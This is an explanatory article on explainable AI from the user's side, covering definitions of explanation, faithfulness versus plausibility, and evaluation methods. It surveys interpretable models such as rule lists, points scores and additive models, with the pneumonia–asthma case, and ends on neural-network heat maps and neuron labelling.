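# Explainable AI from the user's side: deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction

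## What it means for a user to understand an AI output

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who rely on them or are affected by them. The difficulty comes mostly from machine learning. A programmer can state a rule they wrote by hand, but a learning algorithm derives its own rule from past cases, and the result may combine millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Researchers call such a system a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot see or follow what happens in between. From the user's side, explainability is the extent to which a person can grasp the criteria behind an output, which depends on who the person is and what counts as a criterion.

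### One refused loan

A hypothetical applicant asks a bank for $10,000. She earns $40,000 a year and spends 40 per cent of it on existing debts. She has had credit for two years, missed one payment last year, and started her present job eight months ago. A computer model estimates her chance of default at 18 per cent. The bank refuses her because its limit is 15 per cent.

The applicant needs to know whether the bank had her facts right and what she could do to get a different answer. The loan officer, who can overrule the model, needs to know whether this is the sort of case the model gets wrong. For example, the officer may have learned that the missed payment was another bank's mistake, but this helps only if the missed payment affected the estimate. The developer, who has thousands of applicants to think about, needs to know whether the model as a whole relies on corrupted data or on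 patterns that no longer hold. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, similarly notes that the builder of a system may want help with debugging, a regulator may want evidence of compliance, and an end user may want neither. In this section, "users" means people like the applicant and the officer, not the developer. An explanation that suits the developer can be useless to the other two.

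All three might say they want to know "the criteria", and they could mean four different things by it. A very simple model brings this out. Suppose that the bank uses a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

log-odds of default = −2.6 + 0.04 × (debt payments as % of income) + 0.5 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years of credit) − 0.02 × (income in $1,000s)

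The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so a higher total means a higher risk. The applicant's total of −1.5 corresponds to an 18 per cent chance of default, and the bank's limit of 15 per cent corresponds to a total of about −1.73.

| Input | Applicant | Typical borrower | Difference it makes to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments, share of income | 40% | 25% | +0.6 |
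| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Years of credit | 2 | 6 | +0.4 |
| Income | $40,000 | $50,000 | +0.2 |
| Months in present job | 8 | 40 | 0 |

"The criteria" may mean which inputs counted. Four of the five did; the form asked about her job, but the formula doesn't use the answer. It may mean how much each input counted. Debt counted most here, but such amounts always depend on a comparison, and the order could change if she were compared with the average applicant the bank rejects instead of the typical borrower. It may also mean the rule itself, which is the weights together with the 15 per cent limit. Or it may mean what change would have reversed the result. Cutting her debt payments to 34 per cent of income would have brought the estimate just under the limit, and a clean payment record would have brought it down to 12 per cent. Raising her salary to the typical $50,000 would not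 have been quite enough.

These are separate pieces of knowledge. An applicant who is told that debt counted most does not know how much of it to pay off. One who is told "34 per cent" does not learn that avoiding last year's missed payment would also have changed the decision. Someone who can do the arithmetic can work out all the other answers, but only from the complete rule. Even the developer of a large neural network, who has every weight, cannot work out the answers by reading the weights.

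### What the definitions count as success

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set the most demanding target. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha report that the agency defines an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. They describe success as the user knowing why the system did this and not something else, when it will succeed or fail, when to trust it, and why it erred. At the bank, the officer would have to know why the model refused an application, which kinds of applicant it misjudges, and roughly what it will do next week. This knowledge suits someone who works with the system every day, but most of it is of little use to an applicant who may encounter the system only once.

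Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, count a system as interpretable if it can explain itself, or present what it does, "in understandable terms to a human". On its own this settles little, because it leaves "explain" and "understandable" undefined, and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Their account of when people need an explanation is more helpful. Nobody needs one from a machine that sorts letters by postcode, because the task is well understood and mistakes do little harm. People need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty, such as that in the applicant's 18 per cent, which a statistician can express as a margin of error. The bank's wish to lend fairly is incomplete because no one has been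 able to list in advance every form unfairness could take. On this account, an explanation succeeds if it lets someone see a problem that the bank never thought to test for.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", a definition it takes from the computer scientists Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton. Miller adds an account of which causes people want to hear. People usually ask why something happened instead of something else. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls this alternative the foil. A woman refused a loan, for example, could ask three such questions, each with a different true answer. If she asks why she was refused instead of approved, the answer is the factors that put her over the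 lender's limit. If she asks why she was refused when her brother was approved, the answer is whatever differs between them, which may be only a missed payment. If she asks why she was refused now when the lender approved her last year, the answer is whatever has changed since.

Miller also concludes from the psychology that people expect one or two causes rather than the whole list, and that a bare statistic satisfies them poorly. The statement "applicants like you default 18 per cent of the time" is accurate but does not help the applicant understand the decision. For Miller, a display of every factor with its weight, such as the table above, is therefore not yet an explanation, though the applicant might build one from it. He admits that in practice people often leave the foil unspoken, so the system has to ask for it or guess.

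Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) give a measurable definition in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* They call a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". In a small pilot, they showed people different selections of example images, asked them to assign a new image to the right group, and recorded accuracy and minutes per question. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, paraphrases the definition as the ability of a well-informed person to "consistently predict" a model's outputs, which leaves out speed. Success at the bank would mean that the officer reads the next ten applications and correctly predicts which ones the model will refuse.

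This definition is very useful because it gives a numerical measure of understanding, but predicting a system's outputs is different from understanding its criteria. If the bank refused nine applicants in ten, an officer who always answered "refuse" would be right nine times in ten without understanding any of the criteria. An experienced officer might predict well from habit but still be unable to tell an applicant what to change. An applicant could know exactly what would have reversed her own result but have no idea what the model would decide for someone else.

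NIST sets out four principles of explainable AI. The explanation principle requires a system to supply evidence or a reason for its output. The meaningful principle requires that the intended audience can understand that reason. Explanation accuracy requires that the reason correctly reflect how the system reached the output. Knowledge limits requires that the system operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence is high enough. Phillips and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy the explanation principle with a reason that is wrong or unintelligible, which is why they need the other principles. In their example of knowledge limits, a program that identifies birds should report that it found no bird when given a photograph of an apple. Likewise, if the bank's model was trained only on data from salaried employees, it should return no estimate for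 a farmer whose income arrives once a year. This last principle is more about knowing where a system fails than about explaining one output, and it resembles DARPA's "strengths and weaknesses".

### A property of the model, or a relation to the user

The different wordings reflect a disagreement about what kind of thing explainability is. Some researchers treat it as a property of the model. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who defines an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. For example, a model of credit risk might be constrained so that an extra missed payment can never lower the estimated risk. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a cruder version as common practice, in which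 a researcher declares a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then looks for the most accurate model in that class.

If interpretability is defined by model class, anyone can check it by inspecting the model, without recruiting volunteers, and two laboratories will usually get the same answer. But this definition puts a list of four rules in the same class as a list of four hundred. Doshi-Velez and Kim raise this objection, asking whether all the models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable, and how one would compare a model that uses few features with one that works by showing typical examples.

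On the other view, explainability is a relation between an explanation and a particular person. The definitions from DARPA, Miller, Kim and colleagues and NIST fit this view because each requires that somebody understand or predict something. Broniatowski phrases the designer's question as "explainable or interpretable for whom?" The drawback is that no model has a single degree of explainability, so one has to name the user and then find out, usually by experiment, what that user has understood. The loan case still favours this view, because the same formula above is transparent to the developer and nearly meaningless to most applicants. The form of a model still matters a great deal as a cause of understanding, but whether it produces that understanding is an empirical question.

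Researchers use "interpretability" on both sides of this divide and disagree about its meaning. Miller treats it as a synonym of "explainability". Rudin, as Broniatowski quotes her, distinguishes the two by method. For Rudin, an interpretable model is readable as it stands, while an explainable one needs a second model, built afterwards, to account for it. Broniatowski distinguishes them by the user's mental process. For him, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation tells the user what the output means for the decision at hand. In his example of a refused rental application, the explanation consists of the model's coefficients, the applicant's values and a total below the threshold. The interpretation is that someone with no rental history looks like a risk, and that the remedy is to build one up.

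On that usage, ordinary users need interpretation and engineers need explanation. DARPA used the words the other way round, choosing "explainable" over "interpretable" because it cared about human users and the psychology of explanation. Mittelstadt observes that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of these terms, and he reserves "transparency" for information about how people designed, tested and governed a system. Readers of the literature therefore have to check each time which sense is meant. The phrase "interpretable model" causes the least trouble if it is used only for a model whose complete decision rule a person can read.

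### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the bank's letter tells the applicant that her loan was refused because she has not been in her present job long enough. The model never used her time in the job, but she would probably believe the letter, because lenders care about steady employment and eight months is not long. If she stayed in the job for another year, and the only other change was that her credit history grew by a year, the model would put her risk at about 17 per cent and the bank would refuse her again.

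The letter is plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is accurate. The formula with its weights is perfectly faithful, but most applicants would find it neither convincing nor even legible. NIST's principles make nearly the same distinction. Phillips and colleagues note that a system could give its audience intelligible explanations without any of them correctly reflecting its process, so they add explanation accuracy as a principle. They also distinguish explanation accuracy from the accuracy of the decision. A model can refuse a reliable borrower, and the explanation of why it did so can still be faithful.

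Faithfulness comes in degrees, and a short explanation can still be faithful. "Mainly your existing debts" leaves out three of the four inputs that mattered, but it correctly names the main one. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes the same finding at length to a colleague and briefly to friends. A brief explanation is unfaithful if it names a cause that played no part.

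Not everyone ranks faithfulness first in every case. Miller observes that people also explain things in order to persuade, and that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a convincing explanation could matter more than the true cause. It might be better, he suggests, to offer a less likely but more convincing one where the goal is to get people to act in some positive way. He is candid that the explainer's goal and the listener's then differ. For the refused applicant the difference is the whole problem: she wants to understand the decision, and the bank may just want her to accept it. Miller's own distinction between explanation and justification is useful against this temptation. A justification gives reasons why a decision was a good one and need not describe how the system reached it. The letter about her job is a justification in the dress of an explanation. (In some places the law also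 obliges lenders to give the real reasons.)

Users are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The applicant cannot tell from the letter, because the evidence needed to check it is inside the model. Asking people whether they find an explanation good therefore measures its plausibility, and faithfulness needs a separate test.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests by how closely they resemble real use. Most later literature on evaluation uses their scheme or a similar one.

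Functionally grounded evaluation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim call it, involves no human participants. Researchers instead measure a proxy for explanation quality, such as the number of rules in a model. A bank's analysts might show that a new formula needs four inputs where the old one needed forty. This method is cheap and repeatable, but, as they note, it is evidence about understanding only if someone has already shown that people cope better with four inputs than with forty.

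Human-grounded tests use real people on simplified tasks, typically lay volunteers with invented cases. In the simplest, a volunteer picks the better of two explanations, which again measures plausibility. In forward simulation, the volunteer receives an explanation and a new input and has to predict the model's output, even if it is wrong, because the test measures knowledge of the model rather than of who will repay a loan. In counterfactual simulation, the volunteer also sees the output and has to work out what change to the input would produce a different output. In a related variant, the volunteer predicts the model's output for an input that the researchers have altered. Forward simulation applies the definition of Kim and colleagues as a test, while counterfactual simulation comes closer to what the refused applicant wants to know.

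Application-grounded tests put real users on real tasks. For example, loan officers would handle applications, some with explanations and some without, and researchers would count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing how much these explanations help with how much explanations from other people would. Such tests give the most direct evidence of whether an explanation is useful, but they are slow and expensive, and a result from one bank's officers may not hold for another's, let alone for doctors. Under this scheme, researchers should match their claims to the test they ran, so a researcher who has only counted rules should not claim that users understand the model.

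### Where the three approaches came from

Early AI programs reasoned by applying explicit rules to symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print out the steps. Mycin, a medical adviser from the 1970s, is the standard example. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the explainable systems of the 1970s and 1980s as attempts to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. These systems could print their rules in full, but according to Gunning and Aha their explanations still fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

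The programs were costly to build and brittle in practice, and methods that learn from data overtook them. Learned models build their own internal representations, so they have no readable steps to print. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals, presented this problem as a result of AI's success, since the newer models worked better but were harder to explain. The call focused on end users who depend on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions, and it led to a four-year programme whose evaluations included experiments with human users. It also sketched three strategies as "the range, but not the entire space" of what researchers might try, though later writers have often treated the list as complete.

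Deep explanation means changing or extending a neural network so that it learns features people can name or produces explanations along with its outputs. DARPA's examples included associating a network's internal units with recognisable concepts, and training a second network to write explanations, much as other networks write captions for photographs.

The interpretable models strategy is to replace an opaque model with one whose complete decision rule a person can read, such as a short list of if-then rules. DARPA thought these models were worth funding even if they were less accurate, because it assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain.

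Model induction varies the inputs to a model, without changing the model itself, and uses the outputs to infer a simpler, approximate account of how it behaves. Because this requires no access to the model's internal workings, it could apply to almost any system, including a credit model that a bank bought from a supplier who keeps the formula secret.

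## Interpretable models: systems whose rules can be read

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because a person can read its complete decision rule. A learning algorithm derives that rule from past cases, as it would for a black box, but the designer restricts the rule's form. Common forms for data in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, are lists of if-then rules, points scores, and sums of curves.

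### Rule lists

A user reads a rule list from the top and stops at the first rule that fits the case. The following list predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. An algorithm called CORELS derived it from the records of about 6,900 people in Broward County, Florida.

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
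3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences meets the second rule. At 24, with the same record, that person would meet none of the first three rules, so the prediction would change. Anyone reading the list can see this, and can see that the rules don't use information about jobs, families or neighbourhoods.

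Finding an accurate short rule list is much harder than reading one, because the number of possible lists is enormous. Many older methods choose the rule that looks best, then the next best, and never revise earlier choices. Bayesian Rule Lists, which Gunning and Aha give as an early example of the interpretable approach, start from a statistical preference for short lists and sample many candidates to find ones that fit the data well. But Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* that such methods cannot establish how much worse their list is than the best one.

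CORELS, an algorithm designed by Angelino and colleagues, can find a rule list and prove that it is the best. It gives every list a score, equal to the share of people the list misclassifies plus a small penalty for each rule. In the Florida study the penalty was 0.005, so an extra rule was worth adding only if it reduced the error by at least half a percentage point. The algorithm builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest score that any completion of an unfinished list could reach. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.35. If three opening rules already misclassify 34 per cent of the people, no list that begins with them can score below 0.355, so CORELS discards all such lists without checking each one. Once it has scored or discarded every possible list, the best one it has found is provably optimal. The proof applies only to the training data and to lists made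 from the conditions the researchers supplied, of which there were about 122.

When Angelino and colleagues repeated the procedure on ten splits of the data, they got nearly the same list each time, with small changes in the age bands. The lists averaged 66.5 per cent accuracy on people outside the training data. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use and that draws on more than 130 answers and records, reached 66.0 per cent. Neither figure is impressive, since always predicting "no arrest" would be right for the 54 per cent of defendants who faced no new charge. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, so matching it is weak evidence about whether complexity helps. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are a better comparison, and Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant difference there either.

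### Points scores

A points score adds or subtracts a few whole points for each fact and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have written hundreds of these scores by hand, and criminal justice has long used them too. A score that everyone can read can still use bad criteria. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes a 1928 parole score that penalized prisoners for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant.

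A learning algorithm can choose both the facts and the points. According to Rudin, the obvious method of fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights tends to give inaccurate scores. RiskSLIM, which she and Berk Ustun developed, searches directly among whole numbers from −10 to 10 and adds a penalty for every fact that receives any points. One of its cards for predicting arrest has five lines, with totals from −1 (a 12 per cent risk) to 4 (95 per cent).

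The loan applicant from the previous section can score herself on an invented card of the same kind.

| Fact | Points | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments take 35% of income or more | +1 | +1 |
| At least one missed payment | +1 | +1 |
| Less than 3 years of credit | +1 | +1 |
| Income below $30,000 | +1 | 0 |
| 10 years of credit or more | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

On this card the log-odds of default are −3 plus half the total. A total of 1 means an 8 per cent chance of default, 2 means 12 per cent, 3 means 18 per cent and 4 means 27 per cent. The bank's limit is 15 per cent, so it refuses anyone with three points or more. The applicant can see without a calculator that losing any one of her points would have got her the loan. The drawback of this simplicity is that the card treats debts of 36 per cent and 80 per cent alike and changes the score abruptly at 35 per cent.

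### Additive models

A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points with curves. For a yes-or-no outcome its formula is:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a baseline, each x is one input, and each f is a curve that the algorithm learns from the data. The curve's height at a given input value is the amount that value adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. To predict for one person, the user reads one height off each curve and adds the heights to b. The bank's formula in the previous section was the special case in which every curve is a straight line. On a card like the one above, each curve is a series of steps.

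*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives a real example from a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model's curve for age is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, crosses zero at about 70, reaches +0.35 at 86 and then levels off. A straight line could not show that age hardly matters before 50. Being 86 instead of 40 adds about 0.6 to the log-odds, which nearly doubles the odds of death, all else being equal.

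A pure sum cannot represent how the effect of one input depends on another. Caruana and colleagues therefore let the algorithm add terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a user reads as a coloured grid. The algorithm fits the single curves, then ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain. For the pneumonia model, it kept 10 of the 1,035 pairs. One of them shows that cancer raises the risk most among the youngest adults.

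### The asthma patients

The pneumonia model followed a mid-1990s project in which researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers still decided that neural networks were too risky to use on patients.

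The reason was a rule that a less accurate but readable program had produced from the same project's data: patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. The project needed to know how these patients would fare without intensive care, which the records didn't show. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

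The neural networks had almost certainly picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but according to Caruana and colleagues, they worried about what else the networks might have learned that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and therefore looked safe. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, because a doctor could find the weight for asthma and change it.

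Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients, with 46 facts about each, and the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. A doctor who sees this can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it does not push predictions up or down overall, because the algorithm centres every curve so that it averages zero. The researchers also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The 1990s project had missed both of these suspect effects. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently hospital staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

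Caruana and colleagues measured no loss of accuracy from this safety. Their additive model reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees. They report no new figure for a neural network, but earlier networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would make them roughly level with the additive model.

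The case also shows that readers need outside knowledge to judge a model's rules. The asthma curve described the data correctly, but only someone who knew medicine could tell that it was dangerous to act on. The researchers themselves had only a suspicion about lung disease and chest pain. A doctor who redraws the asthma term has to choose its new height largely by judgment, because the records contain few asthmatics who went without intensive treatment.

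### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the model. The usual alternative is a post-hoc explanation, often a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, it could replace it. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, the user cannot tell which explanations are among the 10 per cent that are wrong.

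A model that closely imitates another can still misrepresent how it works. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the Florida data, so an imitation that includes race can reproduce the scores without being faithful to how COMPAS calculates them. This does not show that the scores are fair. CORELS lists, which leave race out, wrongly predict an arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones, about as COMPAS does. But a critic who reads the list can see the likely cause, that the Black defendants in these data were younger on average and had longer records. The critic can then argue about whether a court should consider those factors.

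Rudin also has practical reasons. A judge often knows relevant facts that the model doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A judge who could read the rule would know to allow for the charge's seriousness, just as the loan officer could deduct a point for a missed payment that was another bank's mistake. Long questionnaires also lead to more errors. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three answers.

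She concludes that for some high-stakes decisions the law might forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. She admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that a company can hardly charge for each use of a rule short enough to fit on a postcard. Her argument depends heavily on interpretable models being equally accurate.

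### Does readability cost accuracy?

DARPA assumed that more explainable models usually perform worse. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph, which they call notional, that ranks neural networks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees the reverse. Rudin objects that the graph isn't based on data, that its axes have no units, and that it would be unfair to compare a tree-learning method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. She adds that measuring accuracy on a fixed dataset misses part of the benefit of interpretability. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent, but reading the models exposed faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

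Rudin's theoretical argument relies on what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models whose accuracy comes within some small margin of the best. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Because data are finite and noisy, many different rules can fit them about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read. The recidivism data are consistent with this, since rule lists, random forests and COMPAS all score about the same. Rudin's argument gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields, but doesn't guarantee one in any particular case. It should be weakest where data are plentiful and small details of the input determine the answer, because fewer rules will then fit well.

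The same idea is awkward for users because the reasons they are given can depend on which model the bank happened to choose, even when each explanation is perfectly faithful to its model. The points card and the bank's original formula both put the loan applicant's risk at 18 per cent, but one more year of credit history would get her the loan only under the card. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that this happens with additive models too, where versions that predict about equally well can have noticeably different curves.

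DARPA's programme also softened its assumption of a trade-off between explainability and performance. When it ended in 2021, its managers reported evidence that explainability can improve performance, though they did not expect this in every case. They suggested that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance about what matters in the data. The finding counts against a fixed trade-off, but it mostly concerns systems that produce explanations alongside their outputs, so it only indirectly supports short rules and points cards.

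Large comparisons on tabular data have produced mixed results. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024; journal version 2026), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. Across 68,500 runs, they found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines, a descendant of the pneumonia model, were one of the two best methods for predicting quantities and performed slightly better than the others on yes-or-no outcomes. A bank that tries only logistic regression before turning to a black box may therefore overlook a better readable model.

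Simpler models sometimes perform much worse than complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. On two datasets, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree scored within 0.015 of XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the predictions of many small trees. On another, the better of the two scored 0.448, while XGBoost scored 0.638.

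The strongest black boxes have also improved since Kruschel and colleagues ran their study. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, the leader was a tuned neural network called RealMLP. Tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on many tables, have since overtaken it. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 41 methods on 98 classification datasets, including the four below. An Elo rating summarises how often one method beats another. A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss, as *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains.

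| Method | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the top foundation model | 1,405 | 10% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,090 | 23% |
| Random forest, tuned | 940 | 28% |
| Linear model, tuned | 918 | 32% |

The linear model, the only one of the four that a person could read, almost ties with the random forest. It would beat XGBoost about 27 per cent of the time and the top foundation model about 6 per cent. These figures are evidence of a trade-off, but the most important comparison is missing, because none of the 41 methods is an additive model. Kruschel and colleagues tested additive models, but against older methods. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models stay competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together,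 so the trade-off probably varies with the data.

DARPA's graph and the claim that readability never reduces accuracy are thus both poor guides to any particular decision. Rudin's weaker proposal fits this evidence well, since an organisation that has to report the accuracy of a readable alternative will find out how much accuracy, if any, it would lose on its own data.

### When a readable rule explains little

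A list of rules can be too long to understand, even if each rule is readable. The fourth rule in a list applies only if the first three do not, so someone who reads rule 200 has to keep 199 exceptions in mind. Rudin cites psychologists' estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind, and complains that older algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would do. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels of questions, which still allows up to 64 endpoints, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of branching points.

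Caruana and colleagues ran into this problem with a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to study, so for each patient the researchers showed the six that raised the risk most. Each number was exact, but as they acknowledge, six terms cannot fully explain a patient's risk. For most purposes, the user of such a model is again reading a summary. Experiments are needed to show whether people can use even short readable models as well as their designers hope.

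A short rule is also only as clear as the inputs it uses. Suppose the bank's card gave two points for an "affordability index" below 0.4, and the bank bought the index from a company that kept its formula secret. The applicant could add up her points correctly and still not know what to change. Images pose the same problem, because a rule about the brightness of single pixels would mean nothing to anyone. Rudin accepts that short rules do not suit images, and proposes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with examples a person can recognise.

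Large language models are systems that answer questions in ordinary prose, and nobody knows how to write what they do as a short list of rules, a points card or a set of curves. A bank that only wants to estimate the risk of default can use a points card instead. But if it uses a language model to read each applicant's covering letter and fill in the card's "stable circumstances" line, one of the inputs will come from a black box, even though the card itself will be as easy to read as before.

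## Deep explanation: neural networks made to explain themselves

Points cards and rule lists suit data in a table, but most systems that handle photographs, speech or free text are neural networks. Deep explanation keeps the network and tries to make it easier to understand.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The bank's original loan formula is in effect a network with a single neuron. A large network may have millions, arranged in dozens of layers, and each layer works on the previous layer's output. The weight of 0.04 in the bank's formula is easy to understand because it multiplies a named input, debt payments. A weight deep inside a network might multiply the output of neuron 2,113, which nobody designed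 for any purpose. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the final output, and it doesn't require the numbers in between to stand for anything people have a word for.

### Heat maps and labelled neurons

A heat map colours each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) produced early heat maps from gradients. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which a score, such as the score for "dog", would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. In the bank's formula, the gradient of the log-odds for debt payments is always 0.04. A network's gradients differ from one image to the next, and a small gradient does not always mean that a pixel is unimportant. Suppose a network's score for "bicycle" stops rising once the network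 has clearly detected a wheel. Dimming the wheel slightly then barely changes the score, so the gradient there is close to zero, even though the score would fall sharply if the wheel were missing.

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this problem. It starts from a baseline, often a black image, fades the real image in and averages the gradients along the way:

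contribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for input i on the straight path from b to x

Here x is the real input and b is the baseline. The contributions add up to the difference between the outputs for x and b. If the typical borrower is the baseline, the loan applicant's debts contribute (40 − 25) × 0.04 = 0.6, the same as plain arithmetic gave. The result depends on the baseline, just as the loan figures depended on whom the applicant was compared with. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel always contributes zero, which is a problem if the network is recognising a black cat.

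Heat maps show which part of an image a network responded to, but not which feature of that part. If a dog's face is highlighted, the network could have responded to the ears, the fur or the shape of the muzzle. In an example from Rudin, the heat maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a husky. Some popular heat-map methods also fail automated checks of whether the map depends on what the network has learned.

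Labelling neurons can supply some of the missing content. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, one of 11 that DARPA funded to build explainable systems, matched neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Their system could then turn their activity into a sentence, such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". According to Gunning and Aha, it also highlighted the parts of the image linked to the most influential neurons, retrieved similar training cases and ruled out alternatives. Ruling out alternatives comes close to answering the question Miller thinks people usually ask, why this and not something else.

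*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the matching of neurons to concepts. It used images in which people had outlined and named objects, parts and materials. For each neuron, a program found the regions where the neuron responded most strongly and compared them with the regions outlined for each concept. It measured overlap by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if this figure exceeded 0.04. That threshold is low enough that a "wheel" neuron could respond mostly to areas outside any wheel.

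Labels also mislead when one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Early results were worse in language models. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a layer's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The list can contain millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses language models to write and score the labels.

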